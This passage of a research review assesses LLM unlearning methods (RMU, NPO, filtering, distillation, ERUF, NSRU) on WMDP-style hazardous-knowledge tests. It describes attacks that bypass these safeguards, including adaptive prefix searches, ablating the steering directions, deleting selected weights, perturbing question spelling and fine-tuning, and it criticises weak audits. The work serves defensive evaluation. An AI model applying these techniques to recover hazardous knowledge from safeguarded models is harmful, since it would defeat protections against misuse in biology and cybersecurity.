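Li and colleagues also trained linear probes at every layer on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance.

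For the prompt search, they took one question from each domain, removed the answer options and reworded it so that the base version of Yi-34B refused to answer. They then used GCG, a gradient-guided search, to find a suffix that would make the model answer. This worked on the base model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still writing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one GPU. The first version of the paper concludes that "unlearned knowledge cannot be recovered by linear probing or adversarial attacks".

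Two questions are far too few to support that conclusion. With no successes in two attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack's true success rate is 78%. The comparison with the base model is also less informative than it looks, because the search only had to get past refusal on the base model, while on the unlearned model it also had to undo the scrambling.

The test judged success by whether the model wrote a readable answer. On the biology question, the suffix got the unlearned model to begin with most of the intended opening words, but the model then repeated one word over and over. So the search had made some progress towards its target, and the repetition doesn't show whether the model still had the answer.

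### Why the gradient attack failed

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, explain why GCG would struggle against RMU. GCG uses the gradient of its loss, J, to shortlist replacement tokens. A token can affect J only through the activations, h, so the gradient for a token x is a product:

∂J/∂x = (∂J/∂h) · (∂h/∂x).

The term ∂h/∂x measures how much the activations at layer ℓ depend on the token. If RMU has worked, those activations are c·u + ε for any hazardous input, where ε is a small error. Changing a token then hardly changes h, so ∂h/∂x and the whole product are close to zero. The search still gets a shortlist, but one little better than random.

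To check the premise, Dang and colleagues measured how closely Zephyr's activations on hazardous text aligned with u. The cosine similarity rose towards 1 as they increased c, and at high values of c it was close to 1 for nearly all of the text. They also had the unlearned model generate 30 tokens in reply to each of 3,260 WMDP questions. Its highest logit at each step tended to be lower than the base model's, which is consistent with its gibberish output.

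With c fixed at 6.5, RMU worked when applied at layers 3 to 10 but not at later layers. Activations there already have norms above 6.5, and the forget loss never settled.

GCG's attack was probably also weaker because it puts its string after the question. A language model computes each token's activations from that token and the ones before it, so a suffix can't repair the question's activations once RMU has scrambled them.

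Dang and colleagues treat the vanishing gradient as a form of robustness and cite the failed attack by Li and colleagues as support. But the vanishing gradient only explains why this kind of search fails. A different search, or an attack that doesn't need gradients, might still find the answers.

If every hazardous text produced exactly c·u at layer ℓ, no information about the question would get past that layer, and no later change to the activations could bring the answer back. Under their assumption, whether the rest of the model can still answer depends on what information about the question remains in ε.

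### Removing the added vector

In July 2024, an informal study examined the public Zephyr copy. On hazardous prompts, the length of its activations jumped at the edited layer. The study estimated the direction of the added vector by subtracting the base model's average activations from the RMU model's, once for biology and once for cybersecurity. It then removed both directions from the activations throughout the network.

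This made most of the answers readable again and recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. Some of the readable answers were still wrong. For example, when asked to name a mutation with a certain effect, the base model named one, the RMU model wrote almost nothing, and the repaired model replied fluently that no such mutation was known.

The study concluded that part of RMU's effect was shallow and came from the added vector. The rest seemed deeper, because the knowledge remained inaccessible after the vector was gone. One suggested explanation was that RMU had redirected parts of the edited layers that used to help answer these questions, so they no longer helped. Preliminary tests were inconclusive.

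Łucki and colleagues then calculated a separate direction for each layer instead of using the same one throughout, which removed most of the evidence for a deeper effect. This is the attack that brought biology accuracy back to 64.7%, the base model's level. On cybersecurity, it raised accuracy from 27.7% to 41.6%, or 93% of the way back to the base model's 42.6%. The knowledge that had seemed more deeply removed was out of reach only because the earlier attack was too crude. An auditor who gets 71% back should therefore not assume that the other 29% is gone.

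Removing directions at only the three edited layers recovered all of the lost accuracy on biology questions. Removing a direction at only the last of these layers brought accuracy to 56.7%. This removal comes after all of RMU's edits, so the leftover ε must still have carried enough information for the later layers to answer many of the questions.

The attack doesn't strictly need the base model. Łucki and colleagues also estimated the directions by comparing the RMU model's activations on hazardous questions with its activations on harmless text. Biology accuracy was 52.5% when the harmless text was Wikipedia articles and 54.6% when it was general exam questions, so an attacker with only the unlearned weights could recover around 70% of the lost accuracy.

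### Attacks that reach the model as text

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it tests. Łucki and colleagues searched for a prefix that came before the scrambling started, and they matched the base model's activations at the edited layers so that the search relied less on the gradient RMU had flattened. The search raised accuracy to 53.9% on biology and 35.3% on cybersecurity.

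They also disrupted the spelling of the questions. Inserting characters at regular intervals made the model somewhat more willing to discuss hazardous topics but didn't significantly change its accuracy. They then inserted characters only where a token's activations pointed strongly along the unlearning direction. In the best case, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the base model on the same altered questions. The alterations may also have lowered the base model's score, so the small gap doesn't necessarily mean a complete recovery.

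This procedure never uses the right answer, so it can't be putting the answer into the prompt. The attacker needs the weights to find where to change the question, but anyone can then type the altered version. Jang and colleagues found that RMU resists simple rewording, which makes the success of these small, targeted changes more striking.

To see why the altered questions worked, Łucki and colleagues measured each model's perplexity on the base model's replies to WMDP questions. Perplexity is higher the worse a model predicts a text. The RMU model's perplexity was about 1,600 times the base model's after a plain question, but only about 16 times the base model's after an altered one.

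Readable text was a poor guide to whether an attack had worked. It was fairly easy to find a prefix that made the RMU model answer coherently, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident. Across 24 prefixes, those that restored the most accuracy did not always restore the most fluent text, and some of them left the model unable to hold a conversation. So a test that judges an attack to have failed when the model outputs gibberish, as the original test did, can miss an attack that has recovered most of the correct multiple-choice answers.

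### RMU beside NPO and refusal training

The table expresses Łucki and colleagues' biology scores for their three copies of Zephyr as recovery fractions, with the base model's plain score as the ceiling.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading answers from the middle layers | 6% | 26% | 56% |
| Prefix found by search | 70% | 47% | 58% |
| Deleting selected weights | 70% | 31% | 62% |
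| Removing one direction per layer | 101% | 45% | 62% |
| Retraining on five forget-set examples | 94% | 51% | 81% |
| Retraining on ten safe biology examples | 92% | 66% | 80% |

RMU did worst in every row except the first. In that row, the added vector masked most of the information the logit lens could have recovered, and it probably had the same effect on the original probes.

The weight-deletion result is particularly hard to reconcile with removal. Łucki and colleagues looked for weights that mattered on hazardous text but not for general ability, and set them to zero. These were 0.9% of the RMU model's weights. Deleting weights can't add knowledge of biology, so that knowledge had to be in the weights that remained. The same attack raised accuracy on cybersecurity from 27.7% to 41.8%.

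Łucki and colleagues conclude that, for an attacker, unlearning is not fundamentally different from safety training. This may understate RMU's weakness, since refusal training, which isn't meant to remove knowledge, held up better than RMU against five of the six attacks. The refusal-trained model did lose more general ability, dropping eight points on MMLU compared with one for the RMU model.

NPO is a partial exception. The NPO model showed less hazardous knowledge than the refusal-trained model in every row, which Łucki and colleagues see as a sign of deeper unlearning. But NPO also lowered the MMLU score by six points, and removing the directions lowered it by more than six further points, so part of the low recovery after that removal may come from damage to the model. Retraining on 1,000 safe biology examples fully restored the hazardous knowledge in all three models.

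The comparison covers one model family, and Łucki and colleagues trained the NPO and refusal versions themselves after a limited search for good settings. Attacks might have recovered less knowledge from a better-tuned NPO model, or the model might have kept more of its general ability.

### What the developers had assumed

In reply to the July study, members of the WMDP team said their paper was mostly about attackers who use a model through a company's interface. Such an attacker might pay to fine-tune the model on harmful data, but the company could then apply RMU just before serving it. They added that they had acknowledged the weakness to attacks on the weights. The WMDP paper does report that fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restores performance, and that RMU doesn't reduce this risk for openly released models.

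The reply is fair as far as the product is concerned. But Li and colleagues also claimed that unlearned models are safer because they lack the hazardous knowledge even when jailbroken, and they used probes to check whether the knowledge was gone. Attacks on the weights are a proper test of that claim because it is about what the model contains.

The adapted prefix and the altered questions also complicate the defence of the product, because both reach the model as ordinary text. An attacker would still have to find them without the company's weights, perhaps by working on a public model and hoping the result transfers. There is a little evidence that it might: when Łucki and colleagues gave the questions they had altered for Zephyr to the RMU version of Mixtral, a larger model, its accuracy improved by up to 29%. This could be a relative increase or a number of points, so the gain was somewhere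 between 10 and 29 points. Nobody has shown such a transfer to a model whose weights are secret.

One member of the team wondered whether RMU should still count as unlearning or is closer to a robust kind of refusal. The second description fits the evidence better, since RMU detects hazardous content and disrupts the answer. The detection may be harder to bypass than ordinary refusal training, at least with simple prompts, but the hazardous knowledge is still in the model.

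### The conflict with WMDP++

The results of Diamant and colleagues seem to support the original claim, since they found RMU far more robust than the other methods in WMDP++. For Zephyr, they used the same public copy as Łucki and colleagues, but they trained their own RMU versions of Llama-3-8B. The table gives accuracy on hazardous questions, followed by two measures of what the model could still do.

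| Model and subject | Base model | RMU, plain question | Gradient-guided prefix | DIA | Crescendo | MMLU | Safe near-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, biology | 65.9% | 31.7% | 36.4% | 30.9% | 26.1% | 57.6% | 47% |
| Zephyr, cybersecurity | 41.8% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 31.8% | 26.8% | 57.6% | 46% |
| Llama, biology | 69.1% | 25.0% | 28.1% | 25.7% | 24.8% | 40.2% | 26% |
| Llama, cybersecurity | 44.4% | 26.6% | 26.5% | 26.6% | 26.6% | 23.0% | 25% |

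The Zephyr rows conflict with the earlier work. Both groups call the attack "enhanced GCG", but the prefix recovered 70% of the lost biology accuracy in one study and 14% in the other. The scores under attack differ by 17.5 points on the same 1,273 questions, far more than chance could explain. The prefix also did worse on cybersecurity in WMDP++.

One possible cause is the prompt format. Zephyr is a chat model, so a tester can include or leave out the markers that normally surround a user's message. Łucki and colleagues found several strings that worked in one format and failed in the other. The largest gap was 20 points, with 51.4% in the chat format and 31.2% without it. If Diamant and colleagues searched for strings in one format and scored them in the other, they could easily have got about 36%.

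The plain scores are weak evidence that WMDP++ used the chat format. The RMU model scored 31.7% there, the same as Łucki and colleagues measured with the chat format, compared with 29.9% without it. But the base model's 65.9% matches neither of their figures (63.5% with the chat format and 64.4% without), so the test setups must have differed in some other way too.

The search may also have been less well adapted to RMU. Łucki and colleagues adapted theirs specifically to this method, with changes such as matching activations over the question itself and giving more weight to early tokens. In WMDP++, the attack worked well on most other methods, so it was not simply broken. A general search without those changes would succeed on most methods but fail on RMU, which hides the signal.

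Luck could also account for some of the difference. The result of a prefix search depends on where it starts, and the 24 prefixes that Łucki and colleagues tuned on RMU varied widely in how much accuracy they restored. A group that ran the search once could have ended up with a poor prefix.

The most direct way to settle this is to run the WMDP++ test setup with the prefix that reached 53.9%, both with and without the chat format. If the prefix still reaches about 54% in either format, the weaker result came from the search, and running each group's search several times would show whether its design or luck was responsible. If the prefix falls to about 36% in both, the difference comes from how the two groups present or score the questions. This test would take minutes of computing, compared with hours for a new search.

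The claim that RMU removed the knowledge from Zephyr fails whichever explanation is right, because removing directions, deleting weights and altering the spelling all recovered answers without that prefix. The conflict matters more to a company that wants to know how much skill and effort a text attack on RMU requires.

The Llama results need a different explanation. The best attack recovered only 7% of the lost biology accuracy, which Diamant and colleagues describe as robust erasure. But this version of RMU also lowered the model's MMLU score by a third, which removed more than half of its lead over guessing, and left it near chance on the safe biology questions. The cybersecurity version scored at chance on everything, so its attack scores are uninformative.

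This is much heavier damage than RMU normally does. The three models in the original paper each lost between one and two points on MMLU. Diamant and colleagues chose their settings to balance low scores on hazardous questions against high MMLU scores, but Llama still lost far more on MMLU than those models did. The prefix may have failed because a model this damaged can't answer multiple-choice biology questions at all, hazardous or safe.

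To find out, an auditor could train a milder RMU version of Llama that keeps its MMLU score near 60%, then run the same prefix search on it. The auditor could also remove one direction per layer from the damaged version and test it on the hazardous questions, the safe questions on nearby topics, and MMLU. If all three scores rose, RMU had been suppressing both the model's biology knowledge and its general knowledge. If the safe and general scores recovered while the hazardous score stayed near 25%, that would be the first good evidence in this case that RMU had removed something.

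## Which removal methods hold up best

Auditors need an example of a good result to compare against. The closest they have is a model that never learned the material, because an attack on it has nothing to recover.

### Models that never learned the material

O'Brien and colleagues made their filtered models by checking every training document against a list of technical terms that a language model drew up from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The strictest version dropped any document containing at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the main training set. A milder version passed some of those documents to a small classifier, which restored the harmless ones.

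On the WMDP biology completion questions, where the model never sees the options side by side, the filtered models scored at chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than models treated with circuit breaking (called representation rerouting in earlier sections).

The attacks included putting 16 solved questions in the prompt, automatically searching for adversarial strings, and changing the activations at five layers. The last two were tuned on the models under attack. None had much success on the completion questions, but the activation attack worked surprisingly well on multiple choice. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it taught the models general tricks for picking an option, since the same attack failed when there were no options to compare.

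Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They trained filtered models on biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be wrong, and the models' scores often went up. Because the papers were wrong, the improvement probably came from familiarity with the vocabulary and the test. An auditor should therefore expect even a model that lacks the knowledge to score somewhat higher under attack, at least on multiple-choice tests.

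The filtered models also withstood fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology text, over ten times as much as the models treated after training could withstand. Filtering did no visible harm to general knowledge and little to knowledge of school and college biology. But O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of the biology measure because they overlap with WMDP, and RMU did some of its worst damage in virology.

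These models are small by current standards, and their developers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP biology. A larger model might infer more of the missing material from ordinary biology.

### Ignorance doesn't stop a model from reading

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions that an expert could answer from memory and anyone could answer from the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues predicted this effect, and it means that filtering alone won't protect a product that can search the web.

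Models treated with circuit breaking often failed these questions even when the prompt contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues count this as an advantage and recommend combining the two methods, which gave the best results across their attacks. The failure is useful as protection, but it suggests that the knowledge was not removed, because a model that merely lacks a fact can still read it in the prompt. Circuit breaking seems to disrupt the model's handling of the whole subject, much as RMU does, and fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it.

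The same test could be useful in an audit. If an unlearned model can't find an answer in a passage, its low score without the passage is weak evidence of what it has lost. Passing the test doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, since a model that suppresses only a few particular answers might still read well.

### Training against altered activations

Retraining from scratch is rarely an option, so most developers want a method that works on a finished model. One approach is to attack the model while unlearning it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into the layers before a chosen point, f, and the layers after it, g. For a text x, they look for a change δ to the activations that makes

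g(f(x) + δ)

as likely as possible to produce the unwanted material, with a limit on the size of δ. They then adjust the weights so that the model avoids the material even with δ in place, and repeat. Any prompt has to act through the activations, so the hope is that this training also covers prompts nobody has thought of.

They first applied the new training to a stronger variant of the WHP method, then tested the model with questions in Spanish, jailbreak prompts, and prompts containing either a summary of the Harry Potter books or an excerpt from them. Its worst Familiarity score was 0.039, on the test with the summary. On the same test, the original Llama-2 model scored 0.575, WHP scored 0.071, and the stronger variant without the new training scored 0.116. MMLU fell from 46.7% to 43.9%.

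This is a real improvement, but the comparison relies throughout on Familiarity, a doubtful measure. Lynch and Guo, who also co-wrote this paper, had earlier helped show that WHP retained knowledge despite its low Familiarity scores. The attacks were also standard ones, not adapted to exploit the new defence.

The only attack tested on WMDP was fine-tuning. Repeated training on two forget-set examples raised biology accuracy back to 50.3% for RMU and to 43.0% for RMU with the added training. The added training lowered scores by 1.2 points on MMLU and 2.1 on AGIEval, a collection of human exams. Neither figure separately measures the loss in the subjects closest to the forget set.

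RMU with latent adversarial training held up when Jang and colleagues, a separate group, tested it with reworded prompts, though the model may have been repeating one letter on some of them.

Yuan and colleagues built their defence on the same idea, altering activations at the fourth layer while running gradient ascent (AdvGA) or NPO (AdvNPO). When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was asked about the people it was meant to forget, its answers contained 76.9% of the right words before unlearning, 40.3% after NPO and 15.5% after AdvNPO. On the adversarial questions in that set, the figure after AdvNPO was 12.0%.

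They then ran their own suffix search against the defended models, which is closer to an adaptive attack than the fixed tests above. The score rose about half as much as it had for ordinary NPO, where the largest gain was about 15 points. But they used the usual search algorithm, which wasn't adapted to how the defence works.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the simulated attacker. In a test on one model, a small random change to the activations, with no search, lowered the forget-set score below NPO's, so AdvNPO may partly be a stronger version of NPO.

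AdvNPO substantially damaged neighbouring knowledge, cutting the score on neighbouring facts from 87.6% in the untreated model to 63.3%. The loss of less than 11.6% given in the paper's abstract is measured against the ordinary methods, which had already done damage. General reasoning and factual scores hardly changed, so an audit that checked only those would have missed this loss.

### Moving the behaviour into new weights

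All of these methods except filtering start from weights that contain the knowledge and try to change them enough to remove it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that this can work. They trained a small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone as a control. Then they trained the first model to copy the control's outputs on both languages until the two were nearly indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the first model relearned the language much faster than the control learned it.

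The copy would have passed any audit that compared outputs on that kind of text, even though it retained much of its Korean ability. Matching a control on a benchmark, as SimNPO did on TOFU, is therefore weaker evidence of removal than it seems.

A copy that started from random weights relearned the removed knowledge about as slowly as the control. Lee and colleagues therefore propose unlearning a model by any ordinary method and then distilling it, which means training a new model from random weights to imitate its outputs. Because the new model learns only from those outputs, it doesn't acquire knowledge that the old model retains but never expresses.

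Starting afresh is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. If θ is its weights and N is random noise, the starting point for distillation is

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where α sets how much of the old model to discard and β scales the noise. A larger α gave more resistance to relearning and took more computation to repair. At the strongest settings, in tests on small models, this matched retraining on perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

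The evidence on WMDP is thinner. With α at 0.25, the method slowed relearning in Gemma-2-2B, but it lowered MMLU by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame a short repair phase, which used text amounting to 0.015% of the original training data. They tested robustness only with fine-tuning, so they report no worst-case score under adversarial prompts. Prompts are still worth testing, because distillation copies the teacher's probabilities as well as its chosen words. A teacher that still gives the right answer a slightly raised probability could pass that on to the student.

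### Two proposals from 2026

ERUF, the method of Mahmood and colleagues, tries to erase a person's "signature" from the activations. To find this signature, it averages the activations on prompts about the person and subtracts the average on other prompts. It then suppresses the resulting direction whenever it is unusually strong. Finally, it trains a small add-on to the weights to reproduce the effect of the suppression, which then no longer has to run separately.

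The overall recovery rate was 20%, as reported earlier, but it was 5% when the prompt mixed a clue about the forgotten person with a question about someone else, and 34% when the prompt pressed the model to answer. An answer counted as a recovery if it named the person, contained at least 15% of a list of keywords, or gave certain related tokens an average probability of 2% or more. ERUF's training directly penalizes the tokens of the person's name, so the model was partly trained on what the test measures.

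ERUF did much worse on questions from another benchmark, RWKU. Mahmood and colleagues tested it on the four musicians who also appear there. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the model still produced 60% of the right words, compared with 79% before unlearning. For Taylor Swift, the figure fell only from 90% to 80%. Four people is a very small sample, and some blanks may be easy to guess from context, but this result is much worse than the headline one, even though the questions were ordinary.

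Scores on most general exams barely changed, but two fell by about four points. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also suppress knowledge of related musicians that the model was supposed to keep. They don't claim to delete knowledge irreversibly, and say a broader prompt search or adversarial fine-tuning might recover more.

Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, concentrate on avoiding collateral damage. Their method, NSRU, first records the activations that harmless text produces at each matrix it will edit, and finds the few directions U that account for most of them. It then restricts the edit to the form

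ΔW = s·B·A·(I − UUᵀ),

where A and B are thin trainable matrices and s is a constant. The last factor deletes the part of any input that lies along U. Harmless text lies mostly along U, so the edit has little effect on it, while hazardous text is free to trigger a change. Within that limit, training makes a prepared safe reply more likely and the original answer less likely.

When Ju and colleagues left out the second half of that training on TOFU, the model's replies looked even more like the safe ones, but the original answers were almost as easy to extract as before.

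On Zephyr-7B, NSRU lowered accuracy on WMDP biology from 63.6% to 27.3% and on cybersecurity from 44.7% to 27.7%. The attacks were translations into Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and three fixed jailbreak wrappers. The highest scores under attack were 26.6% in biology and 29.5% in cybersecurity, both from the wrappers. The translated biology scores all fell between 24.43% and 24.67%. Models that just repeated a single letter also kept scoring 24.67%, so the translations may have tested very little.

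### Robust because broken

NSRU stands out for how much other knowledge the model kept. Ju and colleagues compared it with older methods on the same model, using MMLU and some MMLU subjects close to the forget set, such as college biology.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.6% | 57.7% | 64.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.0% | 26.9% | 26.2% |
| GradDiff | 24.0% | 26.9% | 26.2% |
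| NPO | 24.7% | 23.3% | 23.6% |
| RMU | 24.7% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| NSRU | 27.3% | 56.5% | 63.9% |

NSRU has the worst score in the first column, but the other four models would fail an exam in any subject. Gradient ascent and GradDiff have identical scores in all three columns, as two models would if they gave the same letter to every question. No jailbreak would extract biology from them through multiple choice, so they would get excellent scores on a worst-case test.

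The public RMU version of Zephyr scores about 57% on MMLU, so the collapse in this comparison must have come from settings that were far too strong, not from the methods themselves. This makes NSRU's advantage over RMU look bigger than it is. It also means that a developer who tunes a method only for low scores under attack can ruin the model and still do well in an audit.

Removal methods can also damage knowledge closely related to what they target. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AdvGA lowered the score on the forgotten people from 66.2% to 30.2%, which Yuan and colleagues report as an improvement over gradient ascent. But the score on neighbouring facts, which the model was supposed to keep, fell proportionally more, from 72.0% to 24.3%. AdvNPO did much better on the same model, lowering the score on the forgotten people to 18.7% and leaving the score on neighbouring facts at 58.6%.

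Dangerous and harmless knowledge of a subject overlap, so removing the first may unavoidably cause some loss of the second. A model that has truly lost the dangerous parts of virology might do a little worse on harmless virology, even if the removal method was filtering. It is a warning sign if the near-topic score falls as far as the forget-set score, which the near-topic questions in WMDP++ can help detect.

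### Who ran the tests

The teams that developed AdvNPO, distillation, ERUF and NSRU each ran all of the attacks described here on their own method. RMU also looked secure when only its developers had attacked it. Jang and colleagues also ran rewording tests on latent adversarial training. O'Brien and colleagues tested it in combination with circuit breaking, but this is not really an outside check, because Stephen Casper helped lead both that project and the one that proposed the training.

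ERUF and NSRU most need testing with an adaptive attack, because both leave most of the original model in place. ERUF searches the MLPs for a person's signature, on the grounds that models store facts there, but its final edit changes only the attention weights, which move information between tokens. NSRU edits attention weights in the last 16 of Zephyr's 32 layers. The MLPs still store whatever they did before unlearning. An attacker could estimate the direction in which the edit shifts the activations and remove that shift, as others did with RMU and LUNAR. This would be a far harder test than a role-play prompt, though the attack might fail because these edits span more layers than LUNAR's, which changes only one.

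For a developer who can retrain, filtering has the best evidence of resistance, from tests with attacks tuned on the models themselves and very long fine-tuning, and it did little measured damage. Distillation is the most promising choice for an existing model because it also replaces the old weights, but it has not yet shown the same resistance on a realistic benchmark. Among the edits that need less compute, NSRU has the best balance of low scores and preserved knowledge, but it was tested against the weakest attacks.
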